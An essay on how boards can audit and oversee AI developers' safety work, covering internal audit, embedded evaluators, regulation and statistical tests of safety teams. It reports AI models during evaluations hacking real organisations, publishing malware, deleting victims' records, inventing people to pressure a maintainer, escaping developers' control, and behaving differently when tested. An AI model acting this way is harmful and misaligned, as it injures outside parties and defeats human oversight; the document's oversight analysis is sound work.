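The board should control the chief auditor's pay too. An auditor whose bonus depends on the chief executive is under much the same pressure as one the chief executive can fire. At a company about to go public, an auditor who owns a lot of stock could also lose money by reporting something that delays the sale. A committee of directors could set a fixed salary instead, or at least not tie the bonus to launch dates or the share price.

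It also matters which directors receive the findings. At OpenAI, the obvious choice is the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, because it can halt a release. At Anthropic, the obvious choice is the board's safety and risk committee. Its known members are not AI researchers, so they would benefit from an auditor who can tell them whether a test was any good.

An auditor recruited from the safety team might examine a safeguard they helped design. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend a cooling-off period before these auditors audit their former work.

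### Schuett's case for internal audit, and its limits

Schuett argues that developers of the most capable models need internal audit because their own tests can fail in ways that the testers may not notice or report. A team may never test for a particular ability. Laboratory results may not predict what the model does in the real world. The people who test a model may also have built it and want it released. Most tests measure only what a model does, so a model that could recognise a test might behave well only while it was being tested.

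Auditors could look for all of these and check whether the company follows its safety framework. Pausing development is extremely expensive, so everyone involved has a motive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Schuett suggests that auditors attend the meetings, interview staff and read the documents to find out whether people are complying only as a formality.

He also thinks internal auditors could receive complaints from whistleblowers, although he accepts that this isn't their usual role. His example is an engineer who believes a model is starting to seek power, and whose boss threatens to fire her if she speaks up. She could show an auditor secret evidence without sending it outside the company, and the auditor could take it to the board. OpenAI's employees might have used this route in 2026, when the company objected to how some of them dealt with outside safety groups, but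 only if they trusted the auditor to protect them.

One of the three limits Schuett describes is friction, because audits can slow releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods that delayed the model by further weeks or months. He answers that such delays can be in the company's interest, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a demonstration. This is weak support, since auditors of risk management would probably not have caught a chatbot's factual errors. Anthropic's experience in 2026 is more relevant, because it shows that a flaw nobody finds early can also cause delays. After Anthropic discovered that its models had attacked real organisations during tests, it paused some tests and kept its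 riskier training environments idle for several weeks.

Another limit is capture. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper, such as answering questions slowly or making it clear that a difficult auditor has no future at the company. The board can reduce this influence by meeting the auditor privately, but it may not notice if the auditor has stopped asking awkward questions.

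The most serious limit is probably that internal audit depends on able people, and few candidates understand both AI and auditing. Schuett suggests hiring some from each field and training them in the other. Research on IT audits has linked their quality to the auditors' technical competence, and no established method exists yet for auditing the most advanced AI. An auditor who cannot recognise a weak biology test may approve it, and the directors would then trust the result more than before.

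### Why the cheapest audits see the least danger

Gomez and colleagues divide possible audits into three levels:

| Level | What auditors examine | Cost and disruption | How quickly findings go out of date | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests find dangerous abilities and filters block harmful answers | High | Quickly | Theft of the model |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response | Medium | More slowly | How dangerous the model is |
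| Governance | Who decides, what directors are told, and whether the company follows its framework | Low | Slowest | Whether the safeguards work |

Governance audits are cheap because they consist mostly of interviews and reading and need few AI specialists. They also don't delay a release while someone repeats a test. Their findings stay valid longer than those of technical tests, because a company rarely changes who approves its models, while an attacker can find a new way past a filter at any time.

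For the same reasons, auditors at this level learn the least about the danger. They might confirm that a committee met on time, read the right reports and followed every rule before it approved a model, and still miss that the model's filter doesn't work. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company. It had documented its risks and written policies for handling incidents, but it failed to fix known weaknesses in its software, which attackers exploited in a huge data breach in 2017.

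A board with a small audit budget could combine the levels. The auditors would pick one release decision, list the technical claims it depended on, and test the two or three that would do the most harm if wrong.

### Staff, timing and access to secrets

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or have a chief auditor on its staff who brings in outside specialists. Employees know the company well and can examine its secrets without taking them elsewhere, but outsiders may doubt their independence. Outside firms can start quickly and have experience of many companies, but some also sell consulting to the companies they audit, and they might need information that a developer can't safely share. Gomez and colleagues think a chief auditor on staff with outside specialists gives developers the most flexibility. A company can also change its arrangement over time. The British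 bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with an outside firm, and did most of it in-house by 2024.

Auditors in other industries usually examine high-risk areas once a year and low-risk ones every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major AI releases at about 110 days, so an annual audit of a developer's tests might cover one release in three. More frequent audits would help, but each one takes safety staff away from their work. The paper therefore recommends annual audits for stable areas such as governance, automated checks for records such as logs, and more frequent audits only where the risk changes fastest. After a shock, auditors can do a narrower review in six to eight weeks. Updating the audit plan every quarter takes little time, most of it the chief auditor's.

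Access determines how much an audit can establish. Auditors who see only policies and written procedures can judge whether a control is well designed. To find out whether it works, they need incident records and interviews, and often logs and test results. Some of this material would be very dangerous if it leaked, so a company can let auditors view it in a sealed computing environment or for a limited time. OpenAI similarly gave Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, time-limited access to the private reasoning of two models. Auditors would seldom need a copy of a model to check how well the company protects it, because the access logs would be more informative.

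### What Anthropic found in its own records

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that three of its models had each broken into a real organisation's systems.

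The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside partner that provided the test environments.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
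- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. It ran on 15 real systems, and the model used passwords or keys from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic found all three cases within a day of starting the search. The evidence had been in its records since as early as April, and neither of the two victims it had reached had noticed anything. The office of US Rep. Casar wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

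Anthropic conceded much of this in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), writing that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. A company-wide security effort that began in April had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

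The first search also missed some records. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, and discovered a fourth incident that had gone undetected since January. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that in that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to quit before it attacked an outsider's machine. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

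Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed, and that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also disclosed for the first time that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of its victim's records. Anthropic was unusually open about this, but a board that received only the July account would have had incomplete information for six weeks.

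In October the company disclosed further, minor cases. @IT's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that the company decided to cut off internet access in all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring worked.

### An illustrative audit of test environments

The following audit and its figures are imaginary. A developer uses 400 environments for hacking tests. Its own staff built 300 of them, Partner A built 60 and Partner B built 40. The auditors want to know whether a model could escape an environment, and whether anyone would notice.

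Internal auditors first need a standard to measure against. The rules Anthropic wrote for its outside testers in August would work well. Under these rules, testers should close off the internet unless the test needs it, and verify this before every evaluation. They should also state in the instructions which targets are permitted, confirm that the task is possible, and use a live monitor to end any run that goes beyond its scope. Before August, auditors could have used a simpler standard, the developer's own instructions to its models. If the developer tells a model that it has no internet access, an auditor can check whether that is true.

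Checking for open connections wouldn't be enough. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 in July, it deliberately gave the model internet access. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer. Only a clear scope and a live monitor would have helped in that test.

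The auditors have time to examine 60 environments. Suppose that eight of the 400 are open to the internet, all of them built by Partner B. If the auditors choose 60 at random, they have about a 73% chance of including at least one of the eight. If they choose 20 from each builder, the chance is 99.8%, but it would be only 43% if the eight were among the developer's own 300. They still choose 20 from each because the developer knows least about what its partners do. They also compare the list of environments with billing records for use of the models, in case someone left one off.

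The auditors then try to open a harmless web page that they control from a browser inside each environment. They ask for a dated record showing that someone checked the connection before the latest evaluation, and they interview the developer's staff and the partner's staff separately about who is responsible for that check. They also stage a harmless attempt to leave one environment and time the response. They don't rely on the models' written reasoning, because Anthropic found that some of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

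Four of Partner B's 20 environments turn out to be open. The auditors tell the head of evaluations and the board's committee that day, and complete the report later:

- Rating: critical.
- Finding: four of the 20 environments sampled from Partner B could reach the internet, although the instructions said they could not. Nobody responded to the staged escape within five days.
- Possible harm: a model with its safeguards reduced could attack real organisations without the company's knowledge.
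- Cause: the developer thought Partner B checked the connections, and Partner B thought the developer did. The contract gave the job to neither. The team that ordered the tests was responsible for getting results, and no one was responsible for containment.
- Recommendation: stop using all of Partner B's environments, search past records for outside connections, make a named person verify every environment before each evaluation, and install live monitors.
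- Response: the head of evaluations agrees, but needs 60 days to install the monitors. Until then, no outside partner will test a model with reduced safeguards.
- Owner: the head of evaluations.

The cause is the most useful part of the report. If the auditors had written only that four settings were wrong, someone would have corrected them, and the next partner could have made the same mistake.

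After 60 days, the auditors test all 40 of Partner B's environments and a new sample of the others. They stage another escape without warning. They also pick 30 recent evaluations and ask for the record of each check. All the environments are closed, but three of the 30 records are missing. The auditors keep the finding open because the developer promised to check every time, and the connections may have been closed by luck.

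Auditors may well not have chosen to examine this risk before July 2026. Anthropic observed that a test containing only fictional companies may appear low-risk. Auditors who shared that assumption would have ranked the risk near the bottom of their list, just as the company's own security effort overlooked it. A chief auditor might have avoided this by asking where the company ran its most capable models with the fewest safeguards.

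### Whether internal audit improves control

Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with better financial performance, stronger internal controls, better fraud prevention and a decline in perceived risk. He also cites research suggesting that internal audits of IT can improve information security.

Most of these findings are associations, so they don't establish how much of the improvement came from the auditors. A well-run company is more likely to pay for good auditors and also more likely to fix its controls without them. Perceived risk is a weak measure, because managers may feel safer after an audit even if nothing has changed. Counts of problems can understate the auditors' benefit, because a company that hires better auditors may report more fraud only because it finds more.

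A company could get better evidence by randomly choosing which of several similar units its auditors visit first, then having someone else count the control failures in all of them. A bank with hundreds of branches could do this easily. An AI developer has only a few safety teams, each with a different job. It would learn more by tracking how often repairs pass a later test and how many serious problems outsiders find that its auditors missed.

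The research gives a board reasonable grounds to try internal audit, but it comes from other industries. Schuett says that researchers can't study how well internal audit works at AI developers until a developer sets up an internal audit unit.

### Which AI developers have it

When Schuett wrote, no leading developer seemed to have an internal audit function, though he relied on public information and some may have had one without disclosing it. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that anyone was checking developers' governance as a whole or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. The checks they found were mostly external tests of particular models and standard security certificates.

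Internal audit is routine at listed companies, so Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, presumably have internal auditors. Those auditors may never have examined a test of an AI model for biological weapons risk.

Anthropic has come closest in some respects. One of its teams, whose job is to show how the company's methods for controlling models could fail, reviewed its 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models. But internal auditors would also examine how executives make decisions, and would report their findings to the directors. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026). METR may well see as much as an internal auditor would, but it is an outside organisation.

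OpenAI and Anthropic may set up internal audit units as they prepare to go public. New shareholders will want reliable accounts, and Schuett notes that internal auditors have traditionally focused on finance. Directors who also want the auditors to examine safety work will have to include safety in the unit's mandate and hire people who can assess it.

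## Outside auditors and the rules that require them

Even good internal auditors are paid by the company they examine. Directors who want a more independent check can bring in outside auditors, and on September 29, 2026, six American technology companies promised to do so.

### The White House Accord

The promise appears in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page agreement named after the Trump administration's new term for AI. President Trump signed it, as did Elon Musk for xAI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of Google, Meta, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia. As Infosecurity Magazine explains, it asks companies that train and deploy the most advanced models to set up four layers of control:

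1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It also makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

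This is close to the three lines model, with an outsider added as a fourth layer. That layer matters most to directors because it entitles them to hear from the outsider as well as from managers.

According to Business Standard, the accord neither creates a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method, and the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. The four clauses, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), also don't define auditor independence or specify who pays or how often audits take place. Their test is whether controls are "operating as intended", which covers how a control operates but not how well it is designed, so a company could pass with a filter that misses most attacks.

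Signing was voluntary, and the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since brought in outsiders on different terms. OpenAI said its November agreements with four research groups supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

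### Evaluators, auditors and embedded evaluators

The accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator" as though the two jobs were interchangeable. An evaluator tests a model, as METR did when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. An auditor at OpenAI would check whether the company had followed its Preparedness Framework before releasing that model.

An *embedded evaluator* works inside the company for weeks or months. At the delivery firm, this person would have a desk at the depot, read the repair log, talk to the drivers and decide what to examine next.

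Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this arrangement. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier. A company may already use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and nobody can learn about those procedures by testing the model. Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

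Apollo wants to do this work itself, so it stands to gain from the conclusion. But the Hugging Face attack supports the conclusion, because OpenAI was still testing the agents involved.

### Anthropic's terms

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators in a September 12, 2026 essay. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also give outsiders "employee-like access."

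The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting company whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two already ran a joint business group. Some evaluators have argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets criteria for independence, including that evaluators shouldn't hold the company's equity or depend on it financially or operationally. Losing one client wouldn't ruin a company of Accenture's size, but the people who manage the joint business would still regret a harsh report.

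The agreement with METR, which Anthropic announced on October 15, looks much stronger. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic may remove only limited categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

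UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* explains that METR may also tell the public what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified. This discourages the company from using confidentiality to hide an embarrassing result, but it helps less if the secret itself is the danger. Korbak and colleagues warned OpenAI's board committee about developments that would make models harder to monitor, and a new architecture could be one of them. In that case, METR could object to a redaction but be unable to tell readers what worried it.

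Anthropic gives its outside evaluators three levels of access, and METR is the only group at the top. Evaluators in the middle see less but can publish without Anthropic's permission. At the lowest level, groups such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. A director who hears that "independent evaluators" examined a model should therefore ask which level of access they had.

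### OpenAI's terms

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the tasks that OpenAI gave them:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. A second METR assessment, of the company's monitors, has preliminary agreement.
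- Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's job differs from the others' because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's researchers may make OpenAI's models safer, but a board shouldn't count their work as an independent check.

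The table compares three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What they can examine | Tools broadly like those of the company's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
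| Whom they can talk to | Employees, whom Anthropic encourages to share information | Employees on an approved list | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
| What they can publish | Findings, without prior approval | Two reports, after OpenAI requests redactions | One report, after OpenAI requests redactions, with no results on internal-only models |

OpenAI's terms give the evaluators some protection. Apollo Research says OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the pilot. Transluce will report what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused.

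But this is much less access than employees have. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on the approved list, even one who approached Apollo first. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety research group, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

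An invented example shows how much an approved list can hide. Suppose 300 people work on a model's tests, and five of them know that someone switched off a monitor. If OpenAI approved 30 of the 300 at random, the list would have only about a 41% chance of including at least one of the five. Managers who wanted to avoid the subject could leave all five off the list. An evaluator who could search internal messages for the monitor's name might find the problem in an afternoon.

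OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, which Transluce will use to describe its working conditions, is at least a starting point for a standard.

Korbak and colleagues had feared in October that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outsiders narrower access. After the announcement, Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the terms the assessors published support most of the article's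 criticism. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

Mowshowitz is more generous. He agrees that the pilots don't fulfil Altman's pledge, but he welcomes the credible partners and useful investigations, which OpenAI accepted voluntarily. His view seems fair, since the pilots could well uncover serious problems, but a report that found none would cover only what OpenAI agreed to show.

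### How findings reach the directors

The public most needs an outside evaluator to have the right to publish. Directors can read secret material, so for them it matters more what the evaluator saw and whether executives can change the report before it reaches the board.

Under Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit will receive the complete findings, even though OpenAI can ask for redactions in the public version. The complete findings could include results on internal-only models that won't be made public. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee, directly if necessary.

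The committee shouldn't wait for such a dispute. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets any further access it asks for, and an executive might refuse for a poor reason. The committee could ask for a list of refusals every week of the pilot. It could also use its veto to withhold approval of a model until the evaluators had seen what they needed.

Financial auditing offers a model for hiring and paying AI safety evaluators. The U.S. Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a series of accounting scandals, makes the audit committee of a listed company's board responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the outside financial auditor. It also bars the auditor from selling the company many other services. Under a similar rule for AI safety, a committee of directors would choose the evaluator and set the fee, and an evaluator with a joint venture like Accenture's would probably be ineligible.

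Transluce avoids part of the problem because it has no fee to lose. It accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. But a nonprofit that works this way needs donors, and they may not give enough to fund year-round examinations of every developer. It can also fear losing access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but haven't settled the details. If executives decide whether that happens, the evaluators will know while writing their first report that it could lose them the second assessment. The committee could remove this pressure by making the decision itself.

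### What the law requires

Laws can require some of this, but the ones so far deal mostly with published policies and serious incidents.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It doesn't require an outside audit, so a developer could set weak thresholds, keep to them, and still comply. The law also requires these developers to give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone accused in a report.

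New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and imposes similar duties to publish a framework and report incidents.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. How much a board learns from them will depend on what the auditors test. If auditors check only whether a company followed its framework, they could approve a safety team that did everything the framework required and still missed a dangerous capability. Directors would learn more if the auditors also repeated some of the team's tests.

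Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with auditors. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. SB 813 would have let private organisations certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. Certification can attract more people to the work, but if developers can choose their certifier, each certifier has a reason to be slightly more lenient than its competitors.

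The European Commission has the broadest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a developer relies on the EU's Code of Practice, the Commission can also look at how it divides responsibility for risk, including the board's role.

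| Rule | Does it reach the board? | Does it reach the safety team's performance? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Through employees' anonymous reports | Only through incidents and broken commitments |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not its main concern | Only through incidents and broken commitments |
| Illinois's SB 315 | If directors receive the audits | If auditors test the safeguards as well as the paperwork |
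| EU's AI Act | Through the Code's division of responsibility | Yes, if the Commission tests a model or its safeguards |

General laws can also apply. On November 16, the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company and the nonprofit that controls it. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on laws about unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models under strict control while it broke its internal policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky.

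No court has ruled on these claims. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI developer had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published.

If Bonta wins, a developer's public statements about its safety work could be enforceable even if the policy behind them was voluntary. That gives directors a reason to have someone check the statements before the company makes them, though companies might also respond by promising less.

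The case also shows how hard it can be for an outsider, even one with legal powers, to get information. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Safety and Security Committee should be able to say when it first heard that number and how many of those cases it discussed. If it learned the number from the lawsuit, its own reporting system has failed.

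### What public grades can see

Several outside organisations grade AI developers. The best-known set of grades is probably the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. A panel of experts grades each company's safety practices, based on public information and the company's answers to a questionnaire.

When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked whether outsiders had tested o3 before release, OpenAI named the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It said they had received early versions of the model as well as candidates for the final one. A panel grading this answer can check some of it against the testers' own reports, and can give OpenAI credit for early access. The panel can't tell which requests OpenAI refused, or whether a worrying result changed anyone's mind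 about the release.

Other gradings measure things other than safety, such as disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI a score of 0 for explaining how it acquired its training data, although the company had listed broad sources such as public information, partners and users. On such a scale, a reckless company that describes its methods candidly could outscore a careful one that publishes little.

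Public graders can easily see how a board is structured. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* counts 11 directors at OpenAI's nonprofit, only two of whom don't also sit on the company's board. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum its agreement with California required, but not the agreement's intent. The site is openly critical of the company, but anyone can check the count. It is much harder to grade whether those two directors ask good questions at meetings.

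A board shouldn't use a public grade to judge its safety team, since the team could raise the grade by publishing more documents. The questionnaires are more useful because directors could ask to see the evidence for each of the company's answers.

### Whether outsiders correct internal bias

The main argument for outside evaluators is that they don't share the insiders' motives. They have no launch date to meet and no manager whose project they might delay. They also bring different ideas. In the earlier example, independent testers got past a filter about eight times as often as the team that built it.

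That example was invented, and real evidence is harder to interpret. Apollo and OpenAI jointly showed that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, and that models can increasingly favour whatever the grader seems to reward as training proceeds. These findings are useful for any board that relies on test scores. But OpenAI took part in the research and allowed its publication, so the research doesn't show what would happen if outsiders found something the company wanted to keep quiet.

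The small number of researchers is an obvious weakness. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a developer of the most advanced AI. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place permanently in large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of practice. Anthropic searched about 481 million records after its own incidents. Six people each reading 200 records a day for 250 days would get through 300,000, or about one in 1,600.

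Evaluators therefore need AI to read for them, which introduces errors. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the AI agents he used for analysis often produced results that were wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If an evaluator can't repeat a test, neither the company nor the board can tell whether a new result means the model changed.

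Krell is right about coverage, but evaluators can find a serious problem without reading everything. Anthropic found its first three break-ins within a day, once someone decided to look. Outsiders most need the freedom to decide where to look. METR has some of this freedom at OpenAI because it can set its own priorities, but only within one training run and the access OpenAI has agreed to.

Outsiders also need help from the people they are checking. Von Arx says that interviews with employees show evaluators what they have missed. An outsider might test a monitor for weeks without learning that engineers routinely switch it off for certain jobs, which any of those engineers could have told them. This is also a practical reason for developers to protect staff who talk to evaluators, especially at OpenAI after the dismissals.

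## Whether these designs can show that a safety team meets its mandate

An outside evaluator can tell a board that a filter fails or that someone has switched off a monitor, but the directors still have to work out whose fault that is. The safety team may have missed the problem, or it may have reported the problem to executives who refused to delay the launch.

### Three questions about a safety team

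A board can break the judgement into three questions:

- Measurement: did the team measure the risk accurately and report what it found?
- Control: did its safeguards keep the risk within the limits?
- Authority: did the team have the staff, access and power to act, and did executives let it use them?

The economist René Stulz drew up a similar list for banks in 2008. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) summarises it as failing to identify or correctly measure risks, failing to tell top management about them, and failing to monitor and manage them.

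If someone gets past a developer's biology filter, which has a limit of 1%, and obtains usable help with a weapon, the blame depends on what happened beforehand.

| What happened beforehand | Who failed | Where directors could find out |
|---|---|---|
| The team reported a 0.6% failure rate after trying only tricks it already knew | The safety team, on measurement | Results from independent testers |
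| The team reported 5%, had enough engineers, and took four months over a two-week repair | The safety team, on control | Repair dates and staffing records |
| The team reported 5% and asked to block advanced biology questions, but the head of product refused | The executives | The request and the refusal |
| The directors heard about the 5% and extended the breach three times | The board | Its own minutes |
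| The filter was within its limit and one attacker got through anyway | Possibly nobody | All of the above |

In the earlier worked example, 20 serious attempts a year and a 1% bypass rate meant that an attempt would succeed about once every five years. A single bypass therefore doesn't prove that the filter was outside its limit.

It makes sense to establish first what authority the team had, because a team that was refused the testers it asked for may measure badly through no fault of its own.

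In the attack on Hugging Face, warning signs were missed and executives reportedly insisted on running the tests as quickly as possible. Replacing only the head of safety would not have dealt with the pressure to hurry.

### What a quiet year is worth

Directors may be tempted to judge a safety team by whether anything terrible has happened. Some simple arithmetic shows how little they would learn.

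Suppose a company with a good safety team has a 99% chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe, and the same company with a poor team has a 95% chance. A quiet year is then slightly more likely with the good team, by a factor of

0.99 / 0.95 ≈ 1.04.

This factor is called a *likelihood ratio*. Directors who began the year thinking the team was equally likely to be good or poor should end it about 51% confident that it is good. If the years are independent, ten quiet ones give a ratio of 1.04 to the tenth power, or about 1.5 to 1, which would raise their confidence to 60%. They would need 56 quiet years to reach 10 to 1.

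Even ten years is unrealistic, because AI developers replace their models every few months and often reorganise their safety teams. A year without incidents, such as 2026, would therefore be evidence about the people and models in place that year.

The evidence is even weaker when the risks are smaller. The board in the worked example tolerated a 0.1% chance of catastrophe a year. A year without a catastrophe would be only 1.009 times as likely if its safety team kept to that tolerance as if the team let the risk rise tenfold, to 1%.

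A catastrophe would be much more informative. With the original figures, it is five times as likely under the poor team, so directors who started at 50% should lower the chance that the team was good to one in six. But a board can't wait for a catastrophe, and even then it might dismiss a good team that was unlucky.

### Planted faults

Directors can learn more from events they arrange themselves. Someone outside the safety team, such as an internal auditor, could hide ten faults in copies of the company's systems. These might include a disconnected monitor, a biology test with the hard questions removed, and a model secretly trained to give dangerous answers after a particular phrase. The auditor would then count how many faults the team finds in its normal work.

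Suppose a good team finds each fault with a probability of 90%, and a poor team with a probability of 50%. If the team finds eight and misses two, the likelihood ratio is

(0.9 / 0.5)⁸ × (0.1 / 0.5)² ≈ 4.4.

One exercise thus gives the directors about as much evidence as 36 quiet years. The result is also quite sensitive to how many faults the team finds, since each fault found multiplies the ratio by 1.8 and each fault missed divides it by five.

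| Faults found out of ten | Which team the result favours |
|---|---|
| 10 | The good team, by 357 to 1 |
| 9 | The good team, by 40 to 1 |
| 8 | The good team, by 4.4 to 1 |
| 7 | The poor team, by 2 to 1 |
| 6 | The poor team, by 18 to 1 |

A score of seven out of ten is more typical of the poor team, though a director might think it respectable. Auditors should therefore write down what they expect from a good team before they start. They could also use more faults. If the team found 16 out of 20, the same success rate as eight out of ten, the ratio would be about 19 to 1 in favour of the good team.

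These figures assume, among other things, that every team is either good or poor. A mediocre team that finds 70% of faults would be slightly more likely than the good team to find exactly eight, so the result is evidence against this team being poor but does not establish that it is good.

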